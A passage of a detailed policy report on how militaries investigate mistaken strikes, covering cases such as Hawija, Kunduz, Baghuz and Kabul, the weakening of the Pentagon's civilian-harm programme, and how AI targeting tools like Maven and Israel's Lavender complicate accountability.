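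In his covering letter, the American general McKean gives the legal grounds for these deletions, including intelligence sources and methods, internal memorandums and privacy. The Dutch minister had also asked the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, whether parliament could have the complete reports, if necessary in confidence. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the United States refused because only people with the right security clearance could see them.

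Sorgdrager's commission had security clearances, but the Americans still decided which of their secrets to show it. The vetting and the search for a secure office took until spring 2021. The commission does not list a complete copy of the American command investigation among its sources. It spent more than a year arranging talks with the Pentagon and Central Command. A planned visit to Central Command's headquarters was cancelled by Central Command at the last moment, and the commission spoke to Central Command's targeting experts by video link from the Pentagon instead.

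**What the Dutch kept from their own commission.** The Dutch were also responsible for some of the gaps in the evidence. The commission found Dutch archives incomplete and disorganised, and the emails and WhatsApp messages of the minister in office were missing. The Dutch military intelligence service refused a request for files on the integrity of the targeting process because it thought it had answered all the questions, but the commission disagreed.

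The worst lapse involved a video that a Dutch F-16 took over Hawija the morning after the attack. In November 2022 the ministry told the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija that someone had recorded over it. In March 2025, two months after the commission's report came out, the ministry announced that it had found the video. The commission wrote that the footage, taken in clear daylight, showed that the whole industrial zone and part of the nearest residential district had been destroyed.

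The commission reopened its inquiry and asked for the unedited recording and correspondence about a memo from the intelligence service. Its addendum, published in January 2026, concluded that on 9 June 2015 officials had shown the minister and senior staff a compilation with clips from this flight. Anyone watching should have realised that civilians had almost certainly died.

A separate committee under Harm Brouwer investigated why the video had gone missing. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the committee found that the originals had been in archives at two Dutch air bases throughout, and that misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation had kept them from the commission. Brouwer found no evidence that anyone had hidden them on purpose. He also thought the video had added little for the military at the time, because American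 drones had soon taken sharper pictures. The best images of the damage were therefore American, and the Dutch had mislaid their own video, which they could have released without asking anyone.

Another dispute concerned the form on which the commander of the Dutch detachment reported after the attack that he did not suspect civilian casualties. The commission thought he should have recorded a suspicion, but three outside investigators later cleared him, noting that he had phoned the ministry within hours to warn that civilians might have died. They checked more than 500 such forms and found a suspicion of civilian casualties on only one, because commanders reported only what they or a partner had observed. Their conclusion is fair to the commander, but it means the form was almost useless for flagging possible civilian deaths, since a pilot can rarely confirm from the air who was inside a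 building.

In March 2025 the Dutch government accepted all the commission's recommendations and apologised. It acknowledged that for too long it had used uncertainty about the casualties as a reason to stay silent. The defence ministry must now tell parliament within a week of opening an inquiry into possible civilian deaths, and before, during and after each mission it reviews what it can publish. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in Hawija in January 2026 and promised new aid projects, but maintained that the attack had been lawful. The ministry has said that payments to individual victims will probably not be possible.

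The Dutch had the same trouble with a strike on a university building in Mosul in March 2016. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the Dutch Ministry of Defence has admitted killing seven civilians there while acting on American intelligence. The ministry opened its inquiry only in 2023, after journalists reported on the case. The inquiry's report, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026), recommends that future partners agree to tell the Netherlands "directly and without exception" whenever the coalition receives a report of civilian casualties from a Dutch strike, which suggests that allies do not already do this reliably.

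The Hawija strike is an example of the alliance problem without AI. It took place two years before Project Maven began, and there is no evidence that AI decision support helped choose the target.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

An earlier British inquiry had to examine an ally's automated system. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Like the Aegis system on the Vincennes, the computer followed fixed rules and was not a learning model.

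The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic identification signal, perhaps because its equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board criticised the classification rules, which the software's designers had based on missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. It also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace.

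To reach these findings, the board must have had American information about the classification rules, the crew's display, their training and the missing equipment. The published summary doesn't show whether the board also received the battery's recorded radar data and software, or only an American account of them. British engineers would have had to trust the army that fired the missile unless they had the recording, which would have let them check the account themselves, as the US Navy did with the Vincennes tapes.

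Still, the British published more about the role of an American computer in 14 months than the Dutch government published about Hawija in four years. Disclosure was easier because the dead were British airmen, the United States needed its allies to keep flying near its batteries, and nobody had to reveal an informant to explain the error. The summary also called the classification rules too broad without printing the speeds and angles that an enemy could have used to fool the Patriot.

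Another British death in the same war shows that an ally can have a recording and still be unable to show it in court. Five days later, American A-10 aircraft attacked a British convoy near Basra and killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. The British had a copy of the cockpit video, but the coroner had to adjourn the inquest in 2007 because the United States had not agreed to let the court see it. The United States gave permission after The Sun published a leaked copy.

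### The one death Britain admits

British aircraft dropped more than 4,300 munitions on Islamic State targets in Iraq and Syria. The government estimates that these strikes killed more than 4,000 fighters and one civilian. In May 2018 the defence secretary told parliament that a motorcyclist had ridden into the path of a drone strike in eastern Syria on 26 March.

Even this death is hard to match with other records. Airwars' *Session on Wednesday November 29th vital for British military transparency* (2023) notes that the coalition investigated and concluded it had carried out no strike at the location that day. Airwars (2023) could not find the strike in Britain's published logs either. The date or place given to parliament may have been wrong, or the British and the coalition may have kept separate records. The ministry's assessment of the incident would probably show which.

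Airwars asked for that assessment in 2021, and the ministry refused. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom of information law, upheld the refusal in *Ministry of Defence* (2022), mainly on the grounds that release would harm the armed forces and Britain's relations with other states. It accepted that the public interest favoured secrecy. The ministry could rely on an exemption meant to protect relations with allies even though the request concerned a British drone and a British admission.

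Airwars appealed to a tribunal, which heard the case in November 2023. The London Review of Books reported that Alexander Oliver, an official who testified for the ministry, did not know what standard of proof the ministry used to decide whether it had killed a civilian. The hearing also revealed that a minister can reject a finding of civilian harm before it is published. Airwars contrasts this power with practice in other countries.

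The tribunal dismissed the appeal in 2025, the latest ruling in the case. According to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*, the judges nevertheless agreed with many of its arguments. They wrote that the lack of any published procedure could "undermine public confidence as to its integrity and comprehensiveness". This criticism did not oblige the UK Ministry of Defence to release anything. In April 2026 the ministry published a summary of a study of how it deals with civilian harm, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), which states that its duties to civilians are not "aspirational or discretionary". Outsiders still have no file on the motorcyclist to check this against.

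The ministry may have good reasons to withhold drone footage or an ally's report. An ally would have less obvious reason to object if Britain published its own standard of proof. The Netherlands has released a database of every weapon its F-16s used in the campaign, so a partner can publish data on at least its own strikes.

### What shared software adds

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven from Palantir, called Maven Smart System NATO, for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting. No public evidence connects NATO's system or the British AI with a mistaken strike.

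When allies shared separate reports, it was fairly easy to see who had written each one. An American report on a Hawija workshop was still an American document when the Dutch held a copy. Data fusion makes authorship harder to establish. Suppose a headquarters uses software to combine a British radar track, an American satellite image and a German phone intercept, and a language model summarizes them as "vehicle workshop, probably military, no civilians seen". The headquarters produced the summary, but it may reveal something about all three sources, so all three states can reasonably claim a say over its release.

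Each ally that contributes data can add another veto over disclosure. If three states each agree to disclosure nine times out of ten, independently of one another, an investigator gets all three consents about 73 per cent of the time. With eight states, the figure falls to 43 per cent. Governments do not decide independently, since a refusal from Washington would probably lead several others to refuse, but more contributors still mean more chances of a refusal.

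For a strike planned on such a system, control of the records might look like this.

| Record | Likely holder | Who would probably have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and reports | The state that collected them | That state |
| Combined description of the target | The headquarters | The alliance and every state whose data it reveals |
| Log of what the commander saw | The headquarters | The alliance, plus any state whose data was on the screen |
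| Model version and test results | The buyer and the supplier | The buyer, and the supplier for trade secrets |
| Cockpit video | The state that flew the aircraft | That state, unless the video shows an ally's data |

An investigator from the country that dropped the bomb would control only the last of these. In announcing the purchase, NATO did not say who keeps the logs, for how long, or whether a member state can demand them for an inquiry. Under NATO's security rules, each member keeps control of the information it contributes. The Pentagon's Maven is a separate system, so if American staff nominated a target in it and then passed the target to NATO, the alliance's log might begin only when the target arrived.

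If several allies supplied the images used to train a model, an investigator may need permission from each of them to find out why it made a mistake. A replay of the case could fail if one ally refuses to supply its original images. An ally may also have shared data on condition that the others delete it after the operation. In that case, nobody can replay the case properly, even if every government later agrees.

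Software could also make disclosure easier. If each data item has a label showing which state supplied it and who may see it, a program can quickly produce a version of the log without the items that an ally refuses to release. With paper files, officials must check every page. But this works only if a model keeps the labels when it condenses ten reports into one paragraph, and buyers would have to ask for that in the contract.

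### Would partners share less?

Governments defend originator control by arguing that intelligence services share secrets voluntarily and will share fewer if a foreign parliament or court might publish them. The resulting gaps in intelligence could lead to more mistaken strikes. The Netherlands would be especially exposed because it will probably keep depending on larger allies for intelligence.

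An ally may share less intelligence if courts disclose its secrets. American officials warned that they might reconsider intelligence sharing if English judges published seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. The two countries remained close intelligence partners, though British ministers later said that the Americans had become more careful about what they shared. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence Britain lost, because there is no public record of the reports an ally decides not to send.

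The argument is strongest for an informant's report or a new kind of sensor. It doesn't justify hiding which country dropped a bomb, since that fact belongs to that country, although the risk to crews may justify a delay. It is also weak for material the supplier is willing to release. The United States released redacted Hawija files to journalists with no apparent harm to the alliance.

Large suppliers of intelligence also need their partners' aircraft, bases and political support, so a small state has the most leverage before it sends its jets. The Dutch government now plans to seek letters of intent from its usual partners that would settle, before a mission, how they report civilian casualties to one another. The letters could also specify who keeps the software's logs and which investigators may read them, but the published description of the plan mentions only casualty reporting and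 other measures to limit civilian harm.

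## How well have official investigations worked?

American inquiries into mistaken strikes vary a great deal, even when no ally's secrets are involved. In judging an inquiry, it matters whether the investigator was independent of the command that carried out the strike, what evidence the investigator saw, how much the public saw, and whether anything changed afterwards. The strikes at Kunduz, Baghuz and Kabul led to some of the best-known inquiries of the past decade or so. No public evidence shows that AI contributed to any of these strikes, but the inquiries show how much the military discloses when it is under pressure to explain a mistake.

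### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had sent its coordinates to the US military days earlier.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered a command investigation and gave it to three generals from outside his command. They visited the hospital and interviewed more than 65 people. They were only partly independent, because they reported to Campbell, whose troops had requested the strike.

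Their findings were specific. The crew had taken off early, without a normal briefing or the no-strike data, and an electronics failure then cut off the aircraft's video link and messages. After evading what they took for a missile, the crew were too far away for the targeting system to work accurately. When they entered the coordinates of the intended target, a government building that the Taliban had seized, the system pointed to an open field, so they picked the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still relied on the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, and nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

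Campbell told reporters most of this in November 2015. The full file ran to more than 3,000 pages, and Central Command released a long redacted version in April 2016. An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would need to publish the same kind of detail about what the machine indicated at each moment and what people did instead. Kunduz shows that the military can publish such detail about a special operations mission within seven months.

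The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, argued that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military also addressed one of the causes of the strike by ordering crews to load no-strike data before take-off.

MSF did not accept that the US military should judge itself, so it turned to the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments, but it needed their consent to investigate, and neither consented. Even with consent, the commission would have depended on the United States for the cockpit and headquarters records.

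### Baghuz and the inspector general

On 18 March 2019 an American F-15 dropped three bombs on a crowd at Baghuz, the last Islamic State enclave in Syria. An early damage assessment, later reported by The New York Times, put the number of dead at about 70. An Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, asked colleagues to preserve the video and raised the possibility of a war crime. The task force that had called in the strike then investigated it, and found four civilian deaths and no wrongdoing. Central Command never finished reviewing that finding, and later blamed an administrative oversight for the lapse. The public heard little about the strike until the Times published its report in November 2021.

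Korsak took the case to the Pentagon's inspector general, who is supposed to be the safeguard when a command investigates itself. According to The New York Times, the report stalled, and officials removed every mention of the strike from it. Gene Tate, an evaluator in the office who had pressed for action, said he was forced out.

The DoD inspector general finished an evaluation of Central Command's targeting and casualty reporting in May 2021. According to the summary in a later report (DoD Inspector General, 2026), Central Command had followed doctrine before strikes, but its casualty paperwork was too incomplete to show whether its subordinate commands were following policy. The summary does not name any strike.

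After the newspaper's article, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, the head of Army Forces Command. Garrett was outside Central Command and had access to secret evidence. In May 2022 the Pentagon published a short summary of his review and kept the rest classified. Garrett found that the commander had not broken the law of war and had been told that no civilians were in the area. He criticised late reporting and missed procedures at several levels, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

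The military's count of the dead also changed. Central Command had told The New York Times that about 80 people died: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 people it could not classify. Garrett counted 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians. He may have had good evidence for the lower total and for deciding that most of the unclassified dead were fighters, but the summary doesn't include it.

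### Kabul, and what a lawsuit added

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Operators had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it belonged to an Islamic State bomber. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published video evidence that Ahmadi was carrying water containers.

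Austin gave the review to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, who had no part in the operation. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and finished within weeks. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. He also disclosed that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. The report stayed classified, and the Pentagon released a summary of about a page. That December, the Pentagon announced it would not punish anyone.

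The New York Times sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained the strike footage in January 2022 and, a year later, 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's first investigation. The pages showed that analysts thought within minutes that civilians might have died, and concluded within three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. Milley made his remark three days later. Said's summary left out how early the military knew.

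Nothing suggests that an image-recognition program first marked the Toyota as suspicious, but if one had, neither a one-page summary nor 66 redacted pages would necessarily have revealed it. Said could have known about it and left it out as a secret detail about sensors. A short summary can fairly report an inquiry's conclusion while omitting what outsiders need to decide whether software mattered.

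The Kunduz strike received by far the fullest public account. The difference is hard to explain by secrecy alone, since special operations forces were involved there too. MSF was an international organisation with surviving witnesses and a large public following, while the people in Baghuz and Ahmadi's family had to wait for a newspaper to investigate.

### The 2022 action plan

The military punished almost nobody for Baghuz and Kabul, but it changed its policy. In January 2022 Austin ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm, which the Defense Department published that August. The plan drew on nine studies. Two of them, one from Army Forces Command and one from the Air Force inspector general, were almost certainly Garrett's and Said's reviews. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024) reported that the plan took up 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations. Five of the seven it left out dealt only with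 particular operations or parts of the department.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2024 that some Department of Defense (DoD) officials did not know what would count as improvement under the plan, and that one part of the department could not say what the plan was ultimately meant to achieve. Other officials could not see how it applied to cyber and space operations. The DoD Inspector General records that the department rejected GAO's advice to set performance goals and measures, and only partly accepted its advice to clarify how the plan applied there. The rejection of goals and measures matters more now, because without measures neither the programme's defenders nor the officials who later cut it can say how many mistakes it prevented.

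After the Kabul strike, Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell whose job was to challenge the prevailing view, a practice known as red teaming. The action plan included red teaming as a way to prevent mistaken identification of targets. The Army reopened a red team school and held its first course from August to October 2023, and Central Command later used red team analysts when choosing targets in an operation against the Houthis in Yemen. The Army then dropped the training for lack of money, within four years of the Kabul strike. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it was discussing alternatives with a centre at the University at Albany.

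### The inspector general's evaluation of May 2026

The inspector general began examining the action plan in October 2024, before the change of administration, and published the evaluation (DOWIG-2026-084) on 13 May 2026. The plan's 133 actions, grouped under 11 objectives, were due by the end of September 2025, but the department had not fully met any of the objectives by then.

The first assessment, in February 2025, was more favourable. It rated seven objectives mostly complete and four partly complete, although an appendix to the same document lists six and five. The criteria for "mostly complete" were lenient. An objective met them if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could count as mostly complete when most of the responsible offices were only on track. By July 2025 the inspector general had downgraded all 11 objectives to "at risk" because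 one or more offices had stopped work.

Some of the problems began before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge, which included some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. Its last known meeting was that same month.

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each offered Hegseth options to eliminate or greatly reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that advises commands on civilian harm. The Army also recommended scrapping the action plan and the instruction that sets the rules for assessing civilian harm. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. One command told the inspector general that it had largely given up its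 civilian-harm staff and duties by March.

The Army also stopped paying for the data platform, a shared system for recording reports of civilian harm. The platform was due to enter use on 1 October 2025 and would have supported three of the centre's nine legal purposes. The inspector general described it as on track in the main text of the report, but according to the appendix, testers found it unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. The platform may therefore have been a good idea that was badly built. The military has no replacement, so a reviewer cannot easily search across commands for a repeated error, such as several strikes based on the same outdated type of database entry.

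The plan called for minimum standards for civilian harm assessments, including a standard list of questions to answer and sources to consult. The Joint Staff issued general guidance in 2024 but left those standards out, according to the inspector general. A standard list would have been a natural place to ask whether software nominated, ranked or described the target. Without one, each assessor decides whether to ask. This may be one reason Airwars found no assessment that examined the technology behind a target.

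The Joint Staff also standardised the words that intelligence reports use to express confidence, but did not set how confident a commander must be before treating a target as positively identified. If that threshold is unclear for human analysts, an investigator will struggle to say whether a commander was wrong to rely on a program's confidence score of 0.7.

Policy officials did not give the inspector general's evaluators the committee's governing documents, and refused to let them observe a meeting or access the tool that tracked progress. The officials said the tool's data was too poor to be worth reviewing. The Joint Staff replied that it had not used a tool of that name and had checked commands' reports by other means. The evaluators couldn't test either account. Officials declined these requests without Hegseth having to invoke his power to stop an inquiry.

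Evaluating a plan should be much easier than investigating a strike, because it doesn't require informants' names or satellite images. If an inspector general cannot see a committee's rules of procedure, it is hard to be confident that the office would get Maven's log for the Minab school.

The passages redacted from the public version are unclassified and are marked as withheld for operational security and privilege. The redactions include some of the Joint Staff's comments on the draft, so readers cannot see all of the military's objections to the findings.

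### The Pentagon's reply

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered in December 2025 that the department was complying with the law. One statute requires a senior civilian official to be responsible for policy on civilian casualties, and the department had named one. Another requires the centre to operate, and it still had full-time staff. Colby promised reviews of the centre by the end of January 2026 and of the wider policy by the end of the year, so that both would reflect the current leadership's priorities.

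The inspector general did not accept this, because the first statute also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and the second gives the centre specific work to do. This is the better reading, because a staffed office does not satisfy a law that lists nine purposes for it if it lacks the means to carry them out. Still, the inspector general concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, whereas Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says the inspector general found violations.

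The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several criticisms of the committee and to write that the department "continue[s] to meet statutory requirements". The inspector general kept the conclusions, noting that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The Joint Staff agreed only in part with a recommendation to get sample guidance and training from past cases to commands faster, arguing that haste would harm quality. Both recommendations remained unresolved when the evaluation came out.

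Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, Army Times reported. Hegseth testified in May that no country takes more measures to minimise civilian harm, according to Airwars.

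In a letter of 5 July published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026), ten Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth why his department had refused to give the inspector general documents and access. They noted that the promised review of the centre was overdue and asked what had happened to the $11.6 million that Congress had provided for civilian-harm work in the 2026 fiscal year. The department had once estimated that the action plan needed $72.8 million, according to Just Security, so Congress had funded about 16 per cent of it.

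### Was the evaluation a "whitewash"?

Wes Bryant, who headed harm assessments at the centre until 2025, told The Intercept (*Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026) that the evaluation was "completely whitewashed of the truth". He believed the inspector general had ignored that officials had marked the whole programme for immediate shutdown. He said that 90 per cent of its posts had gone, and that what remained of the centre had no budget, authority or view of operations or investigations.

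Bryant is well informed but not neutral, since he lost his job after objecting to the cuts. His charge that officials hid the damage is too strong, because the evaluation describes the proposals to abolish the centre and the loss of staff and money, and warns that the department may not be following a policy that federal law requires. He has a better point about emphasis. The evaluation treats the programme as stalled while Hegseth considers proposals, and gives no figures for how many people had left.

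Other figures support him. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) puts the loss of staff at "approximately two thirds", but its own numbers show a fall from about 40 people to nine, which is more than three-quarters. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, counted more than 160 specialists across the department at the end of 2024. One of its staff wrote in Just Security that about 10 per cent of that workforce remained. The same essay mentions concerns about the inspector general's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had earlier ties to the administration.

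The centre had some involvement in operations. During the 2025 campaign in Yemen, it advised Central Command's assessors on which local groups were reliable sources. It also planned to send them extra staff, but the campaign ended first. This role was much more limited than seeing the files on a strike. Current officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major cases, including Minab.

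Commanders had advised against the cuts. Fadel (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, interviewed Megan Rose of ProPublica, who had seen the results of a Pentagon poll of senior commanders. The poll offered three options: cut the staff by 65 per cent, keep a small central office, or abolish the programme. Every commander opposed the cuts and favoured a strong programme, which they said helped them do their jobs. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible, but nobody can test it without the measures GAO had asked for.

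### The annual count of civilian casualties

Congress requires a yearly report on civilians killed and injured by American forces. The latest, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), covers 2025 and came out in August 2026. It attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. For 2024, the Pentagon reported two deaths and two injuries, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

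The department admitted to 80 deaths in one strike, on the port of Ras Isa, which is a considerable disclosure. But for each strike it gives only the date, the place, the casualties and a paragraph of nearly identical wording. Assessors used American intelligence, images and public sources. They visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested, although that would not obviously have prevented interviews by phone. Remote interviews may be unreliable or put witnesses at risk, but assessors could have weighed those problems case by case. The department decided against payments to the families in all three cases.

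The third paragraph also contains a mistake. It gives 47 killed and 68 injured near Saada, while the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured. If the totals are right, so is the table, since 5 + 80 + 68 = 153 deaths. With the text's figure, the sum would be 132. The error is weak evidence about the quality of the assessment, but it is odd that nobody caught it in a document about only three incidents.

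The department does not say what it hit near Saada. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that it was a migrant detention centre and called for both that strike and the one at Ras Isa to be investigated as possible war crimes. The department also gives no cause for any of the deaths, although finding causes is one of the official purposes of an assessment. Planners may have accepted that port workers would die at Ras Isa, whereas near Saada they may have mistaken the building for something else. These causes would call for entirely different remedies. The document doesn't mention AI, so a reader cannot tell whether assessors asked about it and found nothing, or never asked.

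The count also depends on who is defined as a civilian. It leaves out everyone killed in the American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, because Southern Command assessed that no civilians had died in them. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) put the number killed in those attacks in 2025 at more than 120. An official used the phrase "total whitewash" to describe this annual count, not the inspector general's evaluation. The disagreement is mainly over whether suspected smugglers are civilians, so better evidence about the boats would not settle it.

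Investigations worked better in two older cases. The department now accepts, based partly on site visits and interviews, that a ground operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq killed eight civilians and injured 14 in January 2018. It also added a third death, that of a teenage boy, to its count for an air strike near El Burr in Somalia that April, after civil society groups sent new information and assessors re-examined the strike footage with new methods. They could do this seven years later only because somebody had kept the footage. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, notes that the military still has not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025.

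Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still open in February 2026, about nine months after the campaign ended. The war with Iran has since produced far more reports, and Central Command's civilian-harm team has one person left. In its *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Sen. Jack Reed's office complained that the annual civilian casualty report was months late and that a separate report on Minab was still missing.

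In May, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command about published evidence of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran. He replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." Five days later, according to Just Security, he told the House that he had spent the weekend on the assessments with his team, and that only the Minab school matched an American strike. A weekend may be long enough to compare a list of places with a log of strikes, but it isn't long enough for the assessments described in the department's own policy, which draw on outside evidence and can take months. Israeli forces may well have hit many of the other sites, but nobody outside Central Command can check the comparison because the log is secret.

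### AI in civilian-harm work

While the centre was losing most of its staff, it worked with the Army and industry on a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. This software adds information about civilians to the map that commanders use when planning operations. A defence official told The Intercept that it gave civilians a "better layer of protection". It could have helped in a case like Minab if it had shown a school inside a block marked as a naval base. But the layer needs the same upkeep as the target database. If nobody has entered data on civilians in an area, a commander may wrongly conclude that there are none, and that risk grows as specialists leave.

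The centre also developed the prototype assistant that reportedly saved 97 per cent of staff time in an exercise. It combined AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, with the centre's own guidance on civilian harm, and the centre tested a version connected to Maven. The saving applied only to validating information about civilians in the area of an operation, not to investigating deaths after a strike, and the centre published no error rate. If the assistant checked each item as well as a person had, staff could check many more places. But it would pass on outdated entries faster if it mostly confirmed what was already in the files. Three Army corps have asked for improved versions.

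AI may eventually be used in the assessments themselves. The centre commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, on how to assess civilian harm in a large war. The study suggested that commanders might sometimes need to assess harm across a whole campaign instead of one incident at a time, and recommended using AI to analyse the data. With hundreds of reports from Iran and almost nobody to read them, software that sorts them by place and date, or matches them with strike logs, would be useful. Campaign-wide assessment could also produce the error rates needed to compare AI-assisted strikes with others. But it cannot show why a particular building was on a target list, and a family asking about one strike would get only a campaign-wide estimate.

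Even assessors outside the chain of command may lack independence if they rely on the same data as the people who planned the strike. Suppose Maven helps plan a strike using a database that labels a school as a barracks, and an AI assistant connected to Maven later helps assess the reports of dead children. If the assistant draws on the same database, it may describe the site as a barracks and rate the reports as doubtful. A human assessor can repeat the mistake by trusting the same database, as people did at Minab, but might also look at a public map. Nothing public shows that the military uses the assistant this way. If it ever does, assessors would need at least one source of evidence that did not pass through the targeting system.

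## What can be established about AI-assisted strikes in Gaza?

The US military names Maven and publishes much of its targeting doctrine, but reveals little about how officers used the software for a given strike. By contrast, Israeli intelligence officers have described in some detail how they used two programs, Lavender and the Gospel, in Gaza, but they spoke anonymously and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of their account.

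### What the officers described, and what the military answered

The main source on Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call in April 2024. It drew on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with people in a set of example data that included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets.

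The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings as targets instead of people. The Conversation describes another tool from the same reporting, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list returned home, often to their family.

The IDF (2024) has published a description of the Gospel and Lavender, which it last updated in October 2026. It also gave an account of them in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024.

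| The officers' account | The military's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people at one point | Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was male | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it |
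| The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative | Commanders must assess the expected harm for each strike, not by category |
| The Gospel produced targets "almost automatically" | The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and cannot be the sole basis for a target |
| The army tracked people to their homes and bombed them there | There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

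Most of these replies describe what the military's rules require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. A tired officer can spend 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence. If so, the practice was policy and not just carelessness, and the military's reply would be wrong for that period. The military has given no figures for the number of names, the time officers spent on each or the error rate.

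The accounts conflict over what Lavender is. In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A program that scores people by their resemblance to known militants makes that kind of prediction. One complete entry from the database would show whether the database contained such scores.

The officers' testimony is detailed and firsthand, but it reached the public through one team of journalists, and Fortune could not verify it. Later reporting supports part of it. In December 2024 The New York Times found that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military changed its rules to permit strikes on fairly low-level Hamas members that could harm as many as 20 civilians, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. This makes the officers more credible in general but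 does not confirm what they said about the software.

They also said that intelligence staff knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. This more likely means that nine in ten people on its list were militants than that it correctly classified 90 per cent of the people it scored. If it had scored a million people, 30,000 of them militants, and correctly classified 90 per cent of each group, it would have listed 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people, far more than the reported 37,000. If nine in ten of those listed were militants, then on the officers' numbers about 3,700 were not. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those 3,700 people it attacked.

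Even if the testimony is all true, it describes a general practice and cannot show why a particular family died. A reviewer would need the log for the individual target to establish that, and only Israeli reviewers could get it.

### Who reviews an Israeli strike, and what they may publish

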